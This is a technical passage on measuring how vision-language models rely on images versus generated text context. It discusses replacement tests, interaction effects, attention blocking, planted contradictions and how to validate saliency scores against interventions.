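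The sentence is harder to replace because a new one may change the correct answer. If the task is to classify sentiment towards a named target, the new sentence may also remove the target. For example, a replacement for the tweet "Aleppo before and after" should keep the word "Aleppo" and change the rest. The generated explanation may also quote or paraphrase the original sentence, so some of the original sentence's content stays in the prompt after the swap.

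### Changing the image

The choice of replacement image can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a request was safe given a photo. Each of their 57 text pairs combined one photo with two requests that differed by a single word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both requests correctly. The table gives the number of pairs each model got right.

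| Input in place of the image | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Nothing | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Grey image | 17 | 23 | 12 |
| Another pair's image (mean of three) | 16.0 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| Caption of the original image | 42 | 38 | 24 |

Every replacement except the caption lowered the count by at least 41 per cent, so the models clearly needed the photo's content. But Qwen2.5-VL did worse with a grey image than with none, while InternVL3 did better. Testing only one replacement could therefore rank two models' reliance on images in the wrong order.

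The researchers also built pairs of photos that differed in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one of them. Adding random noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe photo changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28 of the 66 cases that the models had judged correctly, whereas swapping in the safe photo changes the verdict in all 66 by definition.

Local edits like these test one fact at a time, but image editors often change pixels elsewhere too. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues avoided this by copying only the edited region into the original photo. They also asked a question about the edit itself, such as "Is the traffic light red?" In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe photo safe, it answered that question correctly. For the flooded street, the question would be whether the street is under water. If swapping the photo doesn't change the label, the answer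 helps show whether the model failed to detect the flood or detected it but didn't use it.

The results of covering part of an image are harder to interpret. When Lv and colleagues hid up to 75 per cent of the visual evidence, accuracy fell only marginally. They attribute this to models answering from the wording and format of the question. The remaining quarter may also have been enough, since in the pruning experiment described earlier LLaVA-v1.5 kept its accuracy with an eighth of its image tokens in the later layers. Hiding the whole image would help to separate these explanations.

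Comparing the full image with no image has a weakness of its own. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, point out that a word's probability can rise and then fall as parts of an image come back. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into regions, 64 in the finest version they tested, and uses a greedy search to put the most influential regions first. It then scores how far the probability rises above its minimum along the way:

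$$I=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Bigl(p_r-\min_{1\le j\le n}p_j\Bigr),$$

where $p_r$ is the word's probability with the first $r$ of $n$ regions visible. A high score indicates that the word depends on visual evidence, and a low one that it depends on language priors, meaning what the model expects from the text alone.

Suppose a word's probability is 0.60 with no image, then 0.80, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.62 as four image regions are restored one at a time. Comparing the first and last figures gives an effect of 0.02, while EAGLE's score is 0.59. However, the printed formula leaves out the run with no image. If the first region raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and the others leave it there, the score is zero, although the word depends heavily on the image. Including $p_0$, the probability with no image, in the minimum fixes this.

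EAGLE's published comparisons test how it ranks image regions, but not how it divides influence between language priors and visual evidence. When regions were revealed in EAGLE's order, captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average probability of 0.70, against 0.56 for each of two gradient-based methods (higher is better). EAGLE took 436 seconds, compared with 22 and 63 for the other two. In a two-stage prompt, its "language priors" would also include anything the generated context repeats from the photo. Running EAGLE once with the generated context and once with neutral text would show how much the model relies on the context in place of the image.

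### Why single swaps can find almost no reliance

Suppose an analyst swaps the image, the context or both for one post and obtains these logit differences:

| | Own context | Swapped context |
|---|---|---|
| Own image | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Swapped image | 1.6 | −1.0 |

Swapping the image lowers the logit difference by 0.4 with either context, and swapping the context lowers it by 2.6 with either image. Swapping both lowers it by 3.0, the sum of the two effects. Because the image and the context act independently here, single swaps are enough to show that the model relies mainly on the context.

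A second post starts from the same logit difference but behaves differently:

| | Own context | Swapped context |
|---|---|---|
| Own image | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Swapped image | 1.9 | −1.0 |

Now swapping the image causes a drop of 0.1 and swapping the context causes a drop of 0.2, but swapping both still causes a drop of 3.0. The photo and the explanation each provide enough evidence for the label, so removing one leaves the other to support it. The image's effect is 0.1 when the original context is present and 2.8 when it is not. The single swaps alone would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither source and that the label comes from the sentence or the template.

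The interaction between the sources measures this dependence:

$$D(v,s,c)-D(v',s,c)-D(v,s,c')+D(v',s,c').$$

It is 0 for the first post and −2.7 for the second. For the second post, averaging each source's effect over the two states of the other gives 1.45 for the image and 1.55 for the context. This is the same calculation as Yuan and colleagues' rescaling formula, and the two averages always add up to the total. But the nearly equal split does not mean that the model took half its evidence from each source, and all four logit differences are more informative.

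Redundancy is likely in two-stage systems because a good explanation repeats the relevant information in the photo. The safety experiment includes three of the four runs needed to detect it. Qwen2.5-VL judged 43 pairs correctly with the image alone, 42 with the caption alone and 23 with neither, so the two sources were about equally useful. The researchers did not report a run with both. If that count were also about 43, removing either source alone would have made that source seem unimportant.

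Saliency is computed from one run and doesn't use the other three. If the model's response levels off once one source is enough to determine the label, the slopes for both sources may be close to zero. Saliency and single swaps would then agree, but both would miss the model's reliance on the sources.

A negative interaction can also occur when the swapped photo and the original explanation describe different scenes, because the model may simply follow whichever one supports "sarcastic". Repeating the four runs with a grey image and neutral text reduces this problem, since neither supports a label. Adding the sentence as a third source makes eight runs, one for each combination of original and replaced sources. Using three different replacements for each of the seven changed combinations brings the total to 22 short forward passes per post.

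### Blocking attention by layer

Blocking attention leaves the wording and the photo unchanged, so it can test a particular path or a peak in a saliency curve. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) compares two ways of blocking attention to the image. The first blocks it only for the position currently producing a word, while the second blocks it for every position after the image. For a one-word label, the first cuts the direct path, and the second also cuts the indirect paths within the second stage.

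The models had to name a fruit in a photo and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly 64.9 per cent of the time. Blocking the direct path from the image lowered this to 33.4 per cent, and blocking all later positions from the image lowered it to 15.0 per cent. Both blocks applied only while the model was producing the fruit's name. The same blocks lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 65.3 per cent to 46.7 and 28.5 per cent. With only the direct path blocked, much of the visual information could therefore still reach the answer through other tokens. Blocking the image during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy.

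The smallest model showed the opposite order, with 6.4 per cent after direct blocking and 31.1 per cent after full blocking. Gupta and colleagues traced this to an increase in non-fruit answers, including nouns from the arithmetic problem, such as "money". Other models' answers named common fruits or stated that there was no fruit. An analyst should check how much of the total probability the permitted labels still have, because a logit difference between "sarcastic" and "not" can look normal even when the model has become far more likely to output something else.

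Blocking the model's earlier output had a similar drawback. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave an answer about the fruit in only 25.9 per cent of cases, down from 93.8 per cent, and it sometimes repeated "the fruit". A large effect from blocking generated text can therefore reflect broken grammar as well as lost evidence. By contrast, blocking the first token of the prompt, which received about 0.3 of the attention in one example, raised fruit accuracy to 71.1 per cent. This is direct evidence that an attention sink can be unimportant for the answer.

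Longer answers need a different measure. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, blocked attention between groups of tokens in windows of nine layers and measured the change in the probability of the original answer. With $p$ as the probability of all $L$ tokens in the answer and $\hat p$ as the same probability after blocking, the change in per cent is

$$\Delta=100\left(\frac{\hat p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}-1\right).$$

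If the probability of each of 125 tokens drops by 5 per cent, the probability of the whole answer drops by 99.84 per cent. Taking the roots gives a drop of 5 per cent instead. This average can still hide large differences between words. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, blocking the text's access to the image lowered the probability of "near" by 55 per cent and of "of" by 2.5 per cent. For label prediction, it is better to measure only the tokens that distinguish the labels.

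Saporita and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reading text in photos, writing captions and answering questions about charts. In the chart task, they also gave the model its finished reasoning and measured only the final answer, which resembles the two-stage procedure. Information flow from the image to the text was then much weaker than during the reasoning, and minimal in Llama and Qwen. They conclude that the final answer comes mainly from the written reasoning, which matches the one blocked example in *Visual Thoughts*.

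Their sample contained only questions that the models had answered correctly. The reasoning probably already stated the right answer, so it was still available when the image was blocked, as in the second table above. The result shows that the image was hardly necessary once the reasoning existed, but not what the models would have done with faulty reasoning. The "text" group also combined the question with the reasoning, so its score cannot be attributed to generated text alone.

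Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested for such substitutes directly. They measured the gap between a model's logit differences for the safe and unsafe versions of a pair. For pairs that differed in one word of the request, blocking the final position's access to that word in every layer left at least 92 per cent of the gap. Blocking the final position's access to the later text, in a window of layers around the point where the verdict forms, left 18 to 51 per cent. Blocking both left 12 to 20 per cent, so the direct connection to the word mattered once the later text was unavailable.

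For pairs that differed in the photo, cutting the final position off from the whole image in every layer also left at least 92 per cent of the gap. Cutting the image off from the text that follows it left only 24 to 56 per cent. The target row of a saliency matrix would miss most of this dependence on the image.

The study also used a good control. The researchers chose the 20 most important attention heads using half of the text pairs and tested them on the other half. Blocking those heads removed 33 to 59 per cent of the gap, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2 to 9 per cent. Similar controls can test a peak in a saliency curve. If the context's saliency peaks at layer 20, blocking the context in a window around that layer should have a larger effect than blocking it in windows of the same width elsewhere, or than blocking the same number of random tokens.

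### When the text contradicts the image

The generated context and the image normally agree. Making them contradict each other separates their effects, but this test needs controls. *Seeing Is Not Checking* placed one sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, which was either false, true or a neutral remark about examining the image carefully. It analysed only questions that the model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with the true one.

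For photos, the ten models kept the right answer 94.3 per cent of the time with the neutral sentence and 49.8 per cent with the false one. In 46.0 per cent of cases, they gave the exact answer the false sentence implied. The high rate with the neutral sentence rules out the possibility that any inserted text would have caused the errors. Uncertainty about the image is not the main cause either, because the models recovered the right answer only 47.5 per cent of the time even on questions they had originally answered with a probability above 0.99.

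Recovery was higher for charts (69.1 per cent) and for mathematics problems shown as images (77.6 per cent). The researchers suggest that a false number often conflicts with other evidence on the page, whereas a wrong colour for a bathroom wall is as plausible as the right one. Claims about the mood or intention behind a post may be more like the wall colour, but the experiment did not test them.

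Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's message raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery from 17 to 64 per cent but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84 to 37 per cent. Two-stage systems usually put the generated context in the user's message, so results from errors planted in a model's own reasoning may not apply to them. The test should therefore put the context where the real system does.

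Attention to the image poorly predicted which answers would follow the false statement. The researchers compared average middle-layer attention to the image in answers that recovered and answers that did not, for several models and question types. In nine of twelve comparisons, they could not distinguish the two averages. When the model followed the false statement, it still gave the image at least 74 per cent as much attention as when it recovered. The study did not compute attention times gradient, which might have predicted this better.

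To measure which source a model follows, *Words or Vision* collects its answers from the image alone, the text alone and both together. It keeps only the cases where the image-only and text-only answers differ, then reports how often the combined answer matches the image-only answer, the text-only answer or neither. This is easy to reproduce when the answers are labels, but the resulting shares describe only conflicts. A model that follows the context in 80 per cent of conflicts does not necessarily rely on it for 80 per cent of ordinary posts, where the sources mostly agree.

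Telling the model to "judge only from the photo" is not a substitute for removing the context. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), models were instructed to report what either the image or a conflicting caption contained. Accuracy fell for almost all the models on every dataset, compared with inputs that had no conflict.

### Comparing saliency with the measured effects

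Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) made the closest published comparison of saliency with image replacement in *The Image Still Has a Say*. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason about multiple-choice questions and kept the examples it got wrong. With the written reasoning fixed, they replaced the image with a blank, a blurred and an unrelated one. They defined an option's *visual lift* as its probability with the original image minus its average probability with the three replacements. They also measured saliency from the answer tokens to the image by summing the absolute products of attention and the gradient of the option's score.

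At the end of the reasoning, the visual lift was 0.074 for the correct option and 0.015 for the wrong one that the model chose. The saliency scores, averaged over middle-to-deep layers, were 0.954 and 0.099, respectively. Both measures associated the image more strongly with the correct option, by a factor of about 5 for lift and nearly 10 for saliency. The model still chose the wrong option, so a high image score did not mean that the image determined the answer.

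This is limited support for saliency as a measure of reliance. It compares two options for the same image tokens, so it does not test whether image and text scores are comparable. The figures are also averages, and in a related measurement on the model's internal vectors, the correct option had the larger lift in only 61 per cent of the errors. Pan and colleagues describe these measurements as correlational.

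They also moved some attention from answer-related text to selected image patches. On a set of multiple-choice questions, this raised accuracy from 50.6 to 53.8 per cent. Moving the attention to random patches added only 0.4 points, as did asking the model to answer again. The choice of patches therefore mattered, but the method corrected at most 18 per cent of the wrong answers on any benchmark.

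Each saliency score should be tested against the intervention whose effect it estimates. The signed sum for the context in the target row estimates the effect of blocking attention from the target position to the context in that layer, so blocking that connection is the fairest comparison. Replacing the context also removes its influence through indirect paths, which is closer to what a claim about reliance means. If saliency matches the blocking results but not the replacement results, the score works as designed but measures something narrower than reliance on the context.

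*Rank correlation* shows whether posts with larger measured effects tend to have higher saliency. With five posts ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by saliency and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by effect, Spearman's correlation is 0.8. The analyst should calculate it separately for each source. A high correlation for the image does not show that its saliency can be compared with the context's, because ranks ignore the scale of the scores.

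Agreement on the dominant source tests that comparison, but the raw percentage can overstate how well saliency performs. Suppose replacement tests find that the context dominates in 170 of 200 posts and the image in 30. Saliency correctly identifies 158 of the first group and 8 of the second, for an overall agreement of 83 per cent. Always answering "context" would give 85 per cent. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.23 in this example. Posts like the one in the second table need a separate "redundant" category, since effects of 0.1 and 0.2 are too close to establish which source dominates.

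Both statistics need a control. The analyst can recompute them with random token groups of the same size as each source and check whether the real groups do better. Another control uses inputs whose source of evidence is known in advance. In Gupta and colleagues' task, only the photo shows the fruit and only the text contains the arithmetic problem. A saliency score that attributes the fruit's name mainly to the text would fail this control, and the analyst would know that before applying it to ambiguous posts.

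Analysts should set the standard for success before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to present a weak result as a success. An analyst might claim that the context dominates only if its average effect exceeds the image's by 0.5 logits and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero. To use saliency as supporting evidence, the analyst might also require a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a kappa of at least 0.4. These thresholds are judgement calls.

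Using more posts also makes the estimated correlation more precise. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 posts and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. Layers, heads and replacement images should be chosen using posts that are not in the final test. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also built 46 new text pairs after fixing all their analyses, and their main results for text pairs held on the new ones without any adjustment.
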